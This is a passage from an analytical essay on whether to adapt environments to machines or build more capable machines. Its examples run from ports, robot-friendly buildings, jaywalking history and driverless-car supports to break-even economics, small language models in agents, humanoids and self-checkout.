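Container ports use many of the same methods. Rotterdam opened the first automated container terminal in 1993. Driverless vehicles there carry containers between the quay and the storage area, navigating by transponders in the pavement, and automated cranes stack the containers. People stay out of the area where the vehicles run, and lorry drivers from outside the port hand over containers at a separate exchange point.

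The International Transport Forum concluded in *Container Port Automation* (2021) that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated in *The future of automated ports* (2018) that automation cut operating costs by 15% to 35% but also cut productivity by 7% to 15%. Automation may still be worthwhile where wages are high, but it is unlikely to make unloading ships faster.

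A likely reason is that a terminal controls its own site but not the traffic that reaches it. Ships arrive late and in the wrong order, and a storm can send several at once. Experienced crane operators and drivers can improvise when a plan fails, whereas an automated terminal has to replan within its rules. Speeding up one step may also achieve nothing if another is the bottleneck. For example, a faster vehicle will just wait longer at the quay if a worker is still removing the locks that hold the containers together.

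The comparison does not isolate the effect of automation, because expensive ports have more reason to automate and may differ from other ports in many ways. Some ports with automated terminals have also done well. Yangshan, in Shanghai, has a large one and came first in the World Bank's ranking of container ports for 2023, which is based on how long ships spend in port. But the ranking covers all of Yangshan, including its conventional terminals, so it does not show how much automation contributed.

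### Japan's robot-friendly buildings

Unlike mines and warehouses, offices and hotels cannot exclude the public. Since about 2019, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry has promoted what it calls a "robot-friendly environment" in buildings, shops, food factories and warehouses. A robot that can work in any building as it stands will be expensive, but a cheaper one may be enough if owners and suppliers agree on modest changes.

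Lifts can be adapted to suit robots. The care-home robot that Schulze and colleagues built needs a camera, an arm and a laser scanner to ride in an ordinary lift. In a building with a connected lift, a robot can call the lift by sending it a message. The lift reports its floor, signals when its door is open and holds the door until the robot is inside. The robot then doesn't need an arm for the journey, and it is much less likely to miss the lift's arrival, as Schulze's robot did in the office building.

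A connection between robots and lifts is much more useful if every company uses the same one. Suppose five companies make robots and four make lifts. If each pair needs its own connection, engineers must build 20. With a common standard, each company builds one, for a total of nine, and a new robot maker adds one more instead of four. Property companies, robot makers and other firms formed the Robot Friendly Asset Promotion Association in 2022 to write such standards, which cover lifts, security doors and physical features such as steps and slopes.

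Designers can also alter a product and its packaging to keep the robot simple. A robot that fills lunch boxes may struggle to separate thin trays that stick together, or to arrange noodles as neatly as a worker does. A small lip on each tray can keep it apart from the next one, and the meal can be designed to look acceptable however the noodles land.

*Towards Robotic Things in Society* (2019) calls such changes "terraforming" and gives the example of beacons that tell a robot exactly where it is in a shopping centre. It also notes that robots designed for such places will not be versatile enough to work elsewhere in the near future. Japan's standards reduce this problem by making many buildings alike, but they do not help a robot sent to a building whose owner has not adopted them.

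### How walkers lost the street

A century ago, American cities thoroughly altered their streets to suit a machine, the car. *Fighting Traffic*, Norton's (2008) history of that change, argues that streets had to go through a "social reconstruction" as well as a physical one, because people had to change their minds about what a street was for.

Under the older common law, everyone had an equal right to the highway and a duty not to injure others. *A history of "jaywalking"* (2009), a blog post on Norton's book, quotes a 1926 Chicago traffic report that still described this rule. Children played in the road and adults crossed where they liked. "It was drivers' job to avoid you, not your job to avoid them," Norton told an interviewer in an article republished by the History News Network.

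As cars killed more people, many residents wanted to restrict the cars. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition to require every car in the city to have a device limiting it to 25 miles an hour. The car industry campaigned against the measure, and voters rejected it. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), which interviewed Norton, car makers lobbied for jaywalking laws largely to head off strict speed limits and other rules that might have hurt sales.

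The word "jaywalker" mattered as well as the law. A "jay" was an ignorant person from the country, so the term was an insult. In 1920 it was still rare and controversial, but public safety weeks then introduced it to millions, and constant use made it respectable. An article from the University of Virginia (2006), where Norton works, reports that by 1930 people routinely applied it to behaviour once beyond reproach. By then most people had agreed, "readily or grudgingly", that streets were mainly for motor traffic.

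This controlled the environment for the benefit of human drivers. They could drive faster because fewer children were in the road, not because they had become much better at avoiding a child who ran into it. Lobbying is unlikely to explain the whole change, since many walkers would have retreated to the pavement anyway once traffic was fast and heavy. The campaign did more to settle who was to blame if they stayed in the road.

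### Andrew Ng and Rodney Brooks

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona at night, away from a marked crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that Uber's software had not been designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians. Uber could have fixed this by improving the software, but in the summer of 2018 several people in the industry suggested that pedestrians could also help by changing their behavior.

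The best-known advocate of asking pedestrians to adapt was Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose investment fund had backed the driverless-car company Drive.ai. When a reporter from The Verge asked whether a driverless car could handle a pedestrian on a pogo stick, Ng said he thought many could handle one at a crossing, but that bouncing along a highway would be dangerous anyway. Instead of solving the pogo-stick problem with AI, he said, "we should partner with the government to ask people to be lawful and considerate."

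Ng had argued for changes to roads and attitudes in an earlier essay, which Brad Templeton discusses in his blog post *Rodney Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure*. Templeton thought the press had overstated Ng's demands in it for new roads.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to the pogo-stick remarks in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*. He complains that developers had promised cars that would fit into existing streets and end road deaths, but that the cars would now end deaths only if everyone else learned to behave differently. Brooks writes that if governments could change behaviour by asking, they should do so at once, starting with obedience to the law against drunk driving, and save the 35,000 people who die on American roads each year. The psychologist Gary Marcus told the Los Angeles Times that Ng was moving the goalposts, and that if safe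 driverless travel required complete separation from people, trains already provided it.

Ng defended the idea by pointing out that people have learned not to stand on railway tracks and to take care around school buses because children may dart out. The railway example is fair, but trains run on a narrow strip of land that the railway marks and often fences. Brooks notes that driverless airport trains also have glass walls and doors along the platform, which the operator has to provide. The school bus example supports the opposite conclusion, because drivers, who control the dangerous machines, adapt to unpredictable children by slowing down.

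Brooks's point about drunk driving also has consequences for a safety case. Suppose people in a city cross away from marked crossings 100,000 times a day, and a campaign prevents 90% of these crossings. Driverless cars would still encounter 10,000 a day. The campaign would be useful because it would remove most of the chances for a car to make a mistake, but the cars would still need to be able to handle the crossings that remain.

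A German campaign of this kind in the 1960s may have helped reduce pedestrian deaths, but most of the decline would probably have happened without it. The Los Angeles Times also reports an argument that such campaigns work, based on the fall in Germany's pedestrian deaths from more than 6,000 in 1970 to fewer than 500 in 2016. Over the same period, German road deaths of all kinds fell by about 85%, from roughly 21,000 to 3,200, as cars, roads and medical care improved.

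Uber and Waymo both told the newspaper that they meant to build cars for the world as it is. People were changing their behaviour anyway, sometimes unhelpfully. Some pedestrians teased Waymo's cars by repeatedly stepping in front of them, expecting them to stop. Part of the difficulty, Brooks explains in *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, is that pedestrians and drivers in towns usually settle who goes first through a social exchange. On a dark country road, he cannot tell whether a driver has seen him, so he would climb into the bushes.

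Drive.ai tried to replace the signals a human driver gives pedestrians. It painted its vehicles bright orange and gave them screens with messages such as "Waiting for you to cross." In MIT Technology Review's *New Self-Driving Car Tells Pedestrians When It's Safe to Cross the Street*, co-founder Carol Reiley said she fully expected people to change their behaviour around the cars. The screens made that easier by giving pedestrians information, without restricting where they could cross.

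Later events favour Brooks on the main question. In January 2023, California relaxed its jaywalking law so that police may stop a pedestrian for jaywalking only when a collision is an immediate danger. Waymo went on to build two of its largest services there, in San Francisco and Los Angeles. It had to make its cars more capable but did not need the stricter street discipline that Ng had proposed.

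### The supports behind "autonomous" vehicles

Driverless cars may depend on other people in ways their makers seldom advertise. Tennant and Stilgoe (2021) interviewed about 50 developers, researchers and others between 2019 and 2021 for *The attachments of ‘autonomous’ vehicles*. They use "attachments" to mean everything the vehicle depends on, from its own software and sensors to road markings, other road users and public support.

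Some of these supports are physical. Software that has learned to follow white lines may fail where the paint has worn away. A detailed map helps until the street changes. One interviewee described a car that stopped abruptly because wind had knocked a traffic light askew and the light no longer matched the map. Other supports are people. A mapping specialist mentioned a team of 100 in India who labelled laser scans. Remote operators, test drivers and customer-service staff also keep the vehicles moving. Tennant and Stilgoe compare this with the "unmanned" Predator drone, which reportedly needs 168 people to keep it in the air for 24 hours.

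They found developers dealing with these supports in three ways. Some hoped to make them unnecessary through "brute force", by collecting enough data for the car to handle anything. One of them insisted that pedestrians would not need to change their behaviour. Others planned to "solve the world one place at a time", and accepted a restricted ODD. The head of one start-up chose motorways because they were more predictable, but found that investors took the choice as a sign of weak engineers.

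The remaining developers wanted to "reduce the complexity of the space" by changing the surroundings. Some suggested traffic lights that broadcast their colour by radio, so that cars would not have to read it with a camera. One researcher said the job would be much easier if people agreed to use zebra crossings. Another thought outlawing jaywalking might work in China but probably not in the United States. He or she said the need for such drastic measures showed "how dumb the machines are".

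These interviews are good evidence of what developers privately believed, but weaker evidence of what the cars need. Most took place before driverless taxis were common, and some interviewees expected the supports to be temporary. Human drivers also need white lines, traffic lights and ambulances, so driverless cars are not unusual merely because they depend on support. Tennant and Stilgoe make a stronger point when they argue that calling a car autonomous makes it harder for the public to see who is supporting it, and at whose expense.

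During the San Francisco power cut, for example, emergency dispatchers kept phoning Waymo about its stalled cars, so the public paid for some of the work of running a private service that day. A city needs records of such help to decide whether to charge the company for it or require the company to reduce its need for it.

### Consent, cost and shared gains

Amazon pays for its own fences, and a mining company sets the rules on its own roads. Their workers have at least accepted a job, although some may have had little choice. People on a public street have made no such agreement. If a city makes them walk further so that driverless vehicles can run more easily, they are inconvenienced for a service they may never use.

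A small inconvenience to each person can add up. Suppose a city fences a road for a driverless shuttle, and 10,000 walkers a day each need an extra minute to reach a crossing. Together they lose about 167 hours a day. If the shuttle carries 2,000 passengers a day, it has to save each of them five minutes to make up for that. Even then, the time saved goes to people other than the walkers who lost it. The extra minute is also a greater burden for someone who walks with difficulty.

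Brooks feared that if a driverless car hit someone who had not adapted to such cars, people would blame the victim, much as they used the word "jaywalker" to blame pedestrians in the 1920s. Robbins adds that cities might spend money on roads for driverless cars and neglect the roads that people with older cars still need.

Floridi warned in 2011 that people might have to adjust to their technologies because the technologies would not work otherwise. In a symposium published by Syndicate, the bioethicist Alessandro Blasimme takes up Floridi's Kantian question of whether human wellbeing is the purpose of enveloping or people are merely a means to it. Floridi agrees that the question is important and hopes that people can shape their future through better design. That hope is reasonable, but the walkers in the example need to know whether they will have any part in the design.

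Supporters of adaptation can answer that roads and railways also changed how people behave, and few would now give them up. *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019) observes that people generally get out of the way of trains and trams, and that such clear expectations can make machines safer to live with. These precedents refute the claim that nobody should ever have to adapt to a machine, but they do not show that any particular change is fair. The jaywalking campaign, for example, made driving easier by taking away a right that walkers had held for centuries.

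A better reply is that the people who adapt may share the gains. Waymo's lower injury rate includes pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars, so driverless taxis may make even people who never ride in them safer. But Waymo achieved that rate on streets where people cross much as they always have, so it cannot justify a new restriction on pedestrians. The city would need evidence of how much safety the restriction itself would add, and would have to weigh that against the restriction's drawbacks.

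A community can also put a change to a vote, as Cincinnati did in 1923, and can reverse it later, as California partly did a century after the jaywalking campaigns. Voting makes a change more legitimate, although an industry may be able to spend far more on the campaign than its opponents, and children, who lost the use of the street, could not vote. Tennant and Stilgoe warn that a society may become so committed to driverless vehicles before it understands their limits that roads and people have to make up for the shortcomings. If companies had to complete Robbins's list early, voters could see what sort of envelope a machine requires before it arrives and decide whether they want to live in it.

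### Which alterations help people too

A change is easiest to defend when it would be worth making even without the machine. One developer told Tennant and Stilgoe that cities could help driverless cars with improvements that make transport safer in general, such as separate cycle lanes and protected pedestrian crossings. Even these improvements can have opponents, since a cycle lane may take space from drivers or parked cars. Fresh lane markings are less contentious, because they help a tired driver in the rain as much as they help a camera.

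It also matters whether the change adds a choice or removes one. A powered door lets a robot through and also helps someone carrying a child. A door that opens only for a robot's radio tag helps nobody else, though it may do no harm if people have another way through. A fence along a street removes a route people were using. Radio signals from traffic lights help cars and take nothing away from pedestrians, as long as the city keeps maintaining the visible lights.

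Kerb ramps are the most encouraging precedent, because a change that people wanted for themselves also made streets easier for machines. Disabled people in the United States campaigned for the ramps, and federal law now requires them in new and rebuilt streets. They also help people with pushchairs and suitcases, and they let small delivery robots cross the road without climbing a kerb.

Sharing even this kind of improvement takes some care. In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road when a delivery robot waiting on the ramp ahead blocked her way to the pavement. The traffic lights were changing, and she had to force her way up onto the kerb. The university paused the robot trial. The robot needed a rule to wait somewhere other than the ramp, which did not itself need altering.

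## When a narrow machine is cheaper than a capable one

Companies usually alter a place for a machine because they expect this to cost less than building a better machine. The economic argument runs as follows:

1. Preparing a setting for a simple machine costs less than building a machine that can cope with unprepared settings.
2. Buyers pay to have a task done, and won't pay extra for abilities the task does not use.
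3. Developers will therefore build narrow systems instead of general competence.

A hospital that wants meals delivered has no use for a cart that can also fold laundry, but the argument for a narrow machine is weaker for the cart's developer. Much of the cost of general competence is research, which a developer pays for once, while the cost of preparing the environment recurs at every site. A developer with thousands of potential customers may therefore reach a different conclusion from a hospital that needs ten carts. Buyers may also pay for abilities they don't use today if they expect their needs to change.

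### Langlois's case for "idiots-savants"

In 2002, Langlois expected that it would still make economic sense to build "idiots-savants", machines that do a few things extremely well and nothing else, even if engineers learned to build general ones.

He started from Herbert Simon's 1960 essay. Simon predicted that machines would be technically able to do every job in an organisation within 25 years, but he expected people to keep many of those jobs because of comparative advantage. This is the principle that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it. If a computer were a hundred times faster than an executive at making investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, Simon expected the company to give the investments to the computer and the grievances to the executive.

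This division of work depends on computer time being expensive. Suppose the executive costs $100 an hour and the computer $5,000. Investment decisions that take the executive an hour cost $50 by computer, and grievances that take him an hour cost $500, so Simon's division is the cheapest. If the computer's price falls to $500 an hour, the same work costs $5 and $50. The computer is then cheaper for both, and the executive can compete for the grievances only by accepting less than $50 an hour.

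Comparative advantage also determines only which tasks go to machines, not whether one general machine or twenty narrow ones should do them. Langlois relied on a separate argument about speed and volume to answer the second question. A Ford assembly line was fast because the parts that reached it were identical, and a part that differed could stop it. He wrote that changing the environment is "almost always cheaper" than building a machine that adapts to a complex one. He credited this to robotics research but gave no cost figures.

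Langlois distinguished parametric variation, which stays within a known list of possibilities, such as the processors and memory sizes Dell offered its customers, from structural variation, which is everything else. Computers had made parametric variation cheap to handle, so factories no longer had to make identical products. To handle structural variation, companies surrounded the fast process with people, whom Langlois called buffers, who dealt with surprises before they reached it. Their wages are part of the cost of a narrow system, so a comparison that counts only the machine makes the system look too cheap.

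Two of Langlois's examples complicate the case for narrowness. Alexander Lagerman's match-making machines, built in Jönköping, Sweden, combined many steps that workers had done separately, and were narrow only in needing regular materials. The second example is the computer, a general machine that software can turn into "virtually any idiot-savant we choose". In 2002 each new use needed a programmer. A language model that follows written instructions can take on many such uses without a separate program for each, so a company may rent a general model to do a narrow job.

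### A break-even model

A simple model shows how much the number of sites matters. All the figures are invented for illustration. A narrow machine, together with the alterations it needs, costs $1.5 million a site. A general machine needs no alterations and costs $0.5 million a site, but only after $1 billion of research. For *N* sites, the costs in millions of dollars are

narrow: 1.5*N*

general: 1,000 + 0.5*N*

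The two costs are equal at *N* = 1,000. With 200 sites, constraining the settings costs $300 million and the general machine costs $1.1 billion. With 5,000 sites, constraining costs $7.5 billion and the general machine costs $3.5 billion. If research costs *R* and each site costs *a* with a narrow machine and *g* with a general one, constraining is cheaper for fewer than *R*/(*a* − *g*) sites.

This threshold assumes that the research succeeds and that the sites don't change. If the research has a one in four chance of success, and failure means going back to narrow machines, the expected saving falls from $1 million a site to $250,000, and the threshold rises to 4,000 sites. If $1 million of the narrow machine's cost is for alterations to the site, and each site has to repeat them once because its layout changes, the narrow option costs $2.5 million a site and the threshold falls to 500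 sites.

Now suppose another company has already paid for the research and rents out the resulting ability. The $1 billion is spent whatever the buyer decides, so it drops out of the buyer's comparison. With a rent of *r* million dollars a site, the general machine is cheaper when

0.5 + *r* < 1.5, so when *r* < 1.

The choice no longer depends on the number of sites. A company with one site or 5,000 should choose the general machine if the rent is below $1 million.

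The supplier may still need to recover what it spent on the research. With 10,000 sites it could do so by charging $100,000 per site, but with 500 it would have to charge $2 million per site, which nobody would pay. The threshold of 1,000 sites therefore still matters to a supplier planning the research, but it applies to the total across all its customers rather than to a single buyer. If the supplier has already recovered the money from a different product, the threshold no longer applies.

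### Choosing alterations under a budget

A company that decides to alter a site must choose which changes to make. Computer scientists treat this as an optimisation problem called environment design. In *Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments*, Keren, Pineda and colleagues (2017) study the case where the designer and the machine have the same goal and the results of the machine's actions are uncertain.

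In a simple version, the designer has a list of possible alterations, each with a cost, and a budget *B*. For any set of alterations *S*, let *U*(*S*) be the best result the machine can expect to achieve once they are in place. The designer chooses *S* to

maximise *U*(*S*), subject to cost(*S*) ≤ *B*.

Finding *U*(*S*) means working out how the machine should behave in the altered place, so each candidate set is a separate planning problem. With 20 possible alterations there are 2²⁰ sets, or about a million. Keren and colleagues offer two ways to reduce the work. One adds the design choices to the machine's planning problem, so that existing planning software can solve both together. The other searches the possible alterations with a heuristic, an estimate that directs the search towards promising ones.

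*Redesigning Stochastic Environments for Maximized Utility*, a more general treatment, uses a vacuum-cleaning robot as its example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a robot always cleans a 20-square-metre kitchen, then tries to cross a raised threshold into a 30-square-metre living room. It gets across half the time, and then has a 60% chance of cleaning the whole living room. Otherwise it catches on a cable before cleaning any of it. On average, it cleans 20 + 30 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 29 square metres.

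The owner has €50 and two options. A €40 ramp would raise the chance of crossing to 90%, and a €30 cable box would raise the chance of avoiding the cables to 90%:

| Alteration | Cost | Expected area cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 29.0 m² |
| Cable box | €30 | 33.5 m² |
| Ramp | €40 | 36.2 m² |
| Both | €70 | 44.3 m² |

The ramp is the best choice within the budget. Adding both the ramp and cable avoidance would gain 15.3 square metres, more than the 11.7 total of their separate gains, because avoiding cables helps only when the robot reaches the living room. An owner who tests alterations one at a time could therefore reject a pair worth buying.

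The same mathematics applies to altering the place and improving the machine. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which gives a similar definition, allows modifications to the robot as well. For €45, better wheels that cross the threshold 95% of the time would raise the expected area to 37.1 square metres, making them a better choice than the ramp. They would also work in the owner's next flat, but the calculation leaves out that benefit because *U* covers only this one. A robot maker who sells to a million flats would include it. The calculation also leaves out the harm to anyone who trips over the ramp, unless the designer adds it to the costs.

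### When computer vision is worth its cost

Even a narrow system can have fixed costs far greater than the savings it brings a small business. In a small bakery, five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking that ingredients are good enough to use. A camera and a trained model could take over the checking and save about $14,000 a year. But *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the engineering cost of a typical vision system at $1.765 million to set up and about $243,000 a year to maintain.

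Svanberg and colleagues assume a five-year system lifespan and a 5% discount rate, and they allow for employee benefits. On those assumptions, a firm would need to employ about 150 bakers to recover the engineering cost alone. They also considered a "bare-bones" system, with free data and computing, that costs $165,000 to set up and about $123,000 a year to maintain. A firm would still need about 38 bakers to recover that cost.

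They applied this reasoning to 414 visual tasks in American businesses, after asking people familiar with the work how accurate a system would have to be. The tasks that firms could profitably automate accounted for only 23% of the pay for all these tasks. Assuming bare-bones costs, the share rose to 49%. The main estimate is uncertain because it uses the same engineering costs for every task, taken from a single earlier project that forecast time series rather than analyzing images.

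These results support the premise that buyers won't pay for more ability than a task is worth, but they don't show that narrow machines are the cheapest option, since a person was cheaper than the narrow system in most cases. A baker can check flour, knead dough and serve customers, and the bakery pays for this general ability by the hour without having to develop it. Each narrow system has a fixed cost, so a company that automates ten small tasks separately may have to pay that cost ten times.

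Automation is worthwhile for much more work when firms share systems. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a later model in which a firm can automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. If each firm builds its own systems, automation is worthwhile for 10.8% of the pay for visual tasks that computers could technically do. The figure rises to 96.7% if all the firms in a narrowly defined industry share systems, and to 99.6% if the whole economy does. The two figures for shared systems are upper estimates, because they assume that one system suits every firm with the same task. Someone would also still have to sell and install it.

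A narrow system can still have many customers. A service that only inspects welds could serve every car factory in the country. Renting therefore helps narrow systems as well as general ones, and it favours general ones only if the supplier can also spread its costs over different tasks.

Li and colleagues also found that accuracy becomes much more expensive as it approaches perfection. So when each firm builds its own systems, most of the worthwhile automation is partial. The software does the easier part and passes the rest to a worker, much as a driverless car with a small ODD leaves the difficult streets to human drivers.

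### The falling price of capable models

Renting general ability has become much cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, the same score cost $0.0004 a question with GPT-5.6 Luna, about 1/725 of the earlier price.

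The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new, starting at 75-fold a year and slowing to 4.7-fold two years later. Other estimates vary with the method and the task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* puts the decline at roughly five- to tenfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

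Falling prices weaken the case for building small, specialised models, even if those models get cheaper at the same rate as general ones. Suppose a company makes a million calls a year to a general model at 2 cents each, and a specialised model would cost 0.1 cents a call. Specialising would save $19,000 a year, enough to justify $10,000 of engineering. If both prices fall 13-fold, the general model is still 20 times as expensive, but the saving drops to less than $1,500 a year, which is too little to justify the engineering. If the company's use also grew 13-fold, it would still save $19,000 a year.

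The effect on the bakery is less direct. MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, reports that even if costs fell by 20% a year, vision systems would take decades to become worthwhile for firms. A 13-fold fall would probably not shorten that to a few years, because Svanberg and colleagues found that cheaper computing changed their results very little. Most of the cost was engineering and data. A general model would help the bakery mainly by recognising spoiled ingredients without special training. Models that write software could also reduce the engineering cost, for narrow systems as well as general ones.

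Roodman and Bye caution that benchmark scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. A company also pays for failed attempts and for someone to check the results. If a worker paid $30 an hour spends a minute checking an answer, the check costs 50 cents. If the answer itself costs 30 cents, cutting its price to almost nothing reduces the total by only about 38%. A more reliable model that needed checking half as often would save nearly as much.

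### Small models inside agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in many steps, often by calling other software. Most agents use a large general model for every step, even simple ones such as copying a date into a form. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Peter Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia, argues that small models should do most of this work. They call a model small if it runs at a practical speed on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts).

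Belcak and colleagues estimate that serving a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. An agent also needs output in the same format every time, which a small model can learn from examples of the task. They suggest that a company record the calls its agent makes, remove private data, group similar requests, and train a small model on each common group. Usually 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough for each model. *Exstill* (2026), which promotes a processor chip, repeats their estimate that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the large-model calls in three open agent systems.

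Some experimental support comes from *Small Language Models for Efficient Agentic Tool Calling* (2025), in which a small model trained to call software tools did better than general models including ChatGPT and Claude. The paper attributes this partly to large models using most of their parameters for unrelated abilities. The small model's training for the task is a simpler explanation. Testing the effect of size would require giving the large models the same training.

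Critics object that a larger model of the same generation will understand language better even on a narrow task. Belcak and colleagues reply that an agent can break a problem into steps so simple that the extra understanding hardly matters. They accept that "the jury is still out" on a second objection, that providers of large models can keep their computers busy while a specialised model often sits idle.

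Idle time can cancel a large price advantage. Suppose a company rents a computer for $2 an hour to run its own small model. Each call costs 0.02 cents at 10,000 calls an hour, but 1 cent at 200 calls an hour. A shared large model at 0.4 cents a call is 20 times as expensive as the small model at the higher volume, but cheaper at the lower one. The small model is cheaper only above 500 calls an hour.

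Mistakes matter too. Siraj and Barbati (2026), in *When Is Smaller Greener?*, compare models by what they use per completed task, because a failed attempt still costs money and energy. In their example, a small model gets each step right 95% of the time and a large one 99%, but the small one uses a tenth of the energy per call. All the steps must succeed, and the agent starts again after a failure. On a 20-step task the small model succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰) and the large one 82%. The small model needs more attempts, which cuts its energy advantage from ten times to about four. The advantage vanishes at the number of steps *n* for which

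(0.99 ÷ 0.95)ⁿ = 10, so *n* ≈ 56.

On anything longer, the large model uses less energy.

Siraj and Barbati tested 15 models on two artificial tasks and measured the energy their processors used. At 20 steps, a model with 3 billion parameters needed a tenth as much energy per completed task as one with 27 billion. At 100 steps, a model with 1.7 billion needed almost four times as much as one with 8 billion. Their formula for the task length at which the larger model starts to use less energy gave a result within the observed range in 72 of 88 cases. Small models may still suit long tasks, because if special training raised a small model's accuracy from 95% to 99% a step, it would use a tenth as much energy as the larger model at every length.

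*Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) reports that, over 40 tasks, moving an agent from a small model to a large one raised its success rate by 26.7 percentage points and its cost by 2.7 cents a task, or about 10 cents for each additional success. A company would gladly pay that to avoid sending a customer the wrong refund, but perhaps not to sort old photographs.

Belcak and colleagues recommend using small models by default and calling a large one when a request needs it. A system built this way has to detect when a request is too hard for its small model, which is the same kind of problem as a car detecting that it has left its ODD. Small models also keep getting more capable. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on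 several measures. A company that chooses a small model to save money may therefore get a fairly general one.

### Humanoids and purpose-built robots

In robotics, purpose-built machines still do nearly all the commercial work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 industrial robots installed in factories in 2024, most of them fixed arms or similar machines. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, many of them to laboratories and universities.

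The case for a humanoid is that buildings, tools and vehicles already suit the human body, so a machine of the same shape should require fewer alterations to them. One design could also do many jobs, so its maker could spread research and factory costs over a much larger market. In the break-even model, the humanoid is the machine that costs $0.5 million a site and $1 billion to develop.

Early factory and warehouse jobs have used little of this generality. In 2024 the logistics company GXO began renting Digit, a two-legged robot made by Agility Robotics, for a warehouse in Georgia. Digit lifts plastic boxes off wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor, and had moved 100,000 boxes by November 2025. At a BMW factory in South Carolina, a humanoid from the company Figure spent much of 2025 placing sheet-metal parts in a fixture for conventional robots to weld. Figure reported that the humanoid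 loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours. Each humanoid did one repetitive job at a prepared station, alongside purpose-built machines.

A two-legged robot is also harder to stop safely than a wheeled one. A wheeled cart stands still when someone presses the emergency stop, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on that person. Agility therefore kept Digit in an area separated from people, so even a human-shaped robot required changes to the workplace.

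A buyer might reasonably choose a humanoid for a single job. Suppose a fixed machine costs $200,000 and a humanoid that works just as fast costs $300,000. If the job stays the same for six years, the fixed machine is cheaper. If the product changes every two years and each change requires a new machine, the factory spends $600,000 on three fixed machines, while the humanoid needs only retraining. The premise that buyers won't pay for unused ability is too strong here, because the factory expects to use that ability later. But the humanoid would have to match the fixed machine's speed and learn each new job cheaply, and success at a few stations does not show that today's humanoids can do either.

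Cheaper AI models will help with a robot's software, but they will not make its motors, hands and batteries 13 times cheaper each year. A purpose-built robot can also use a more capable model. A robot arm that learns to pick unfamiliar objects becomes more general even though it has no legs, and it may be the better purchase for a warehouse with a flat floor.

### So-so automation at the checkout

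A narrow machine can be cheaper for the company that buys it without saving much work overall. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe "so-so" technologies, which are just good enough for firms to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers they replace. Automation displaces workers from a task, but it can also lower costs, so people buy more and firms hire elsewhere. A so-so machine displaces as many workers as an excellent one but lowers costs much less, so it leads to less of this hiring.

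Acemoglu has used supermarket self-checkout as an example. The machine can be simple because manufacturers print a barcode on almost every packet and customers do the difficult parts. They find the barcode, turn it towards the scanner, identify loose vegetables and pack the bags. An employee still has to check ages and deal with errors.

Suppose a cashier costs a shop $1.00 per basket, and self-checkout costs 90 cents, including the machine, the attendant and extra theft. The shop saves 10 cents. If the customer spends an extra minute scanning, and values that time at $15 an hour, the customer loses 25 cents. The total cost rises from $1.00 to $1.15, but the shop still buys the machine because the customer's 25 cents doesn't appear in its accounts.

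If the machines also shorten the queue by two minutes, the customer gains a minute overall, and the total cost falls to 65 cents. Some people also prefer not to deal with a cashier. Self-checkout can therefore be worthwhile for customers, depending on whether the shop uses the machines to reduce waiting or only to reduce staff. The shop may also save less than it expected. In 2024 the American chain Dollar General removed self-checkout from about 12,000 shops, largely because of theft and other stock losses.

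A less capable machine can be the better choice. Amazon's Just Walk Out system used cameras and shelf sensors to work out what customers had taken, so they could leave without scanning anything. In 2024, Amazon replaced it in its larger American grocery shops with trolleys that had built-in scanners. People had also reviewed some of the Just Walk Out purchases, although Amazon disputed reports of how many.

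The clothing chain Uniqlo reduced the customer's work by altering the product, adding a radio tag to each garment. Customers drop their shopping into a box that reads all the tags at once. The checkout is still a narrow machine, but customers don't have to find and scan each barcode. A tag costs a few cents, which is a much larger share of the price of an onion than of a shirt.

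## Whether driverless-car developers restricted or generalised

In 2014, Autor repeated a saying among computer scientists that Google's driverless car drove on maps instead of roads. Engineers had mapped by hand the exact position of every road, signal, sign and fixed obstacle, and the car steered by comparing this map with its laser scans. It braked and turned for other traffic by itself, but if a fixed feature of the street differed from the map, it signalled its human operator to take over. For this reason, Autor compared the car to "a train running on invisible tracks".

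Google's driverless-car project became the company Waymo in 2016. If developers constrain the setting instead of improving the machine, Waymo and its rivals would have stayed close to Autor's description. Their service areas would have stayed small, because engineers would have to prepare every street. Each new city would have cost about as much as the last, because little of that preparation would carry over. Cities would also have begun altering roads for the cars.

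On the rival view, developers start in a small domain because the car cannot yet handle a larger one, and they keep improving the car. If so, service areas should grow, each new city should need less local work, and the cars should continue to use roads built for human drivers. Both views predict a small service area at launch, so only what happened after launch can distinguish them.

### Waymo's service area since 2020

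Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, where the streets are wide and the weather is mostly dry. It then added harder conditions and more cities:

| Date | Change |
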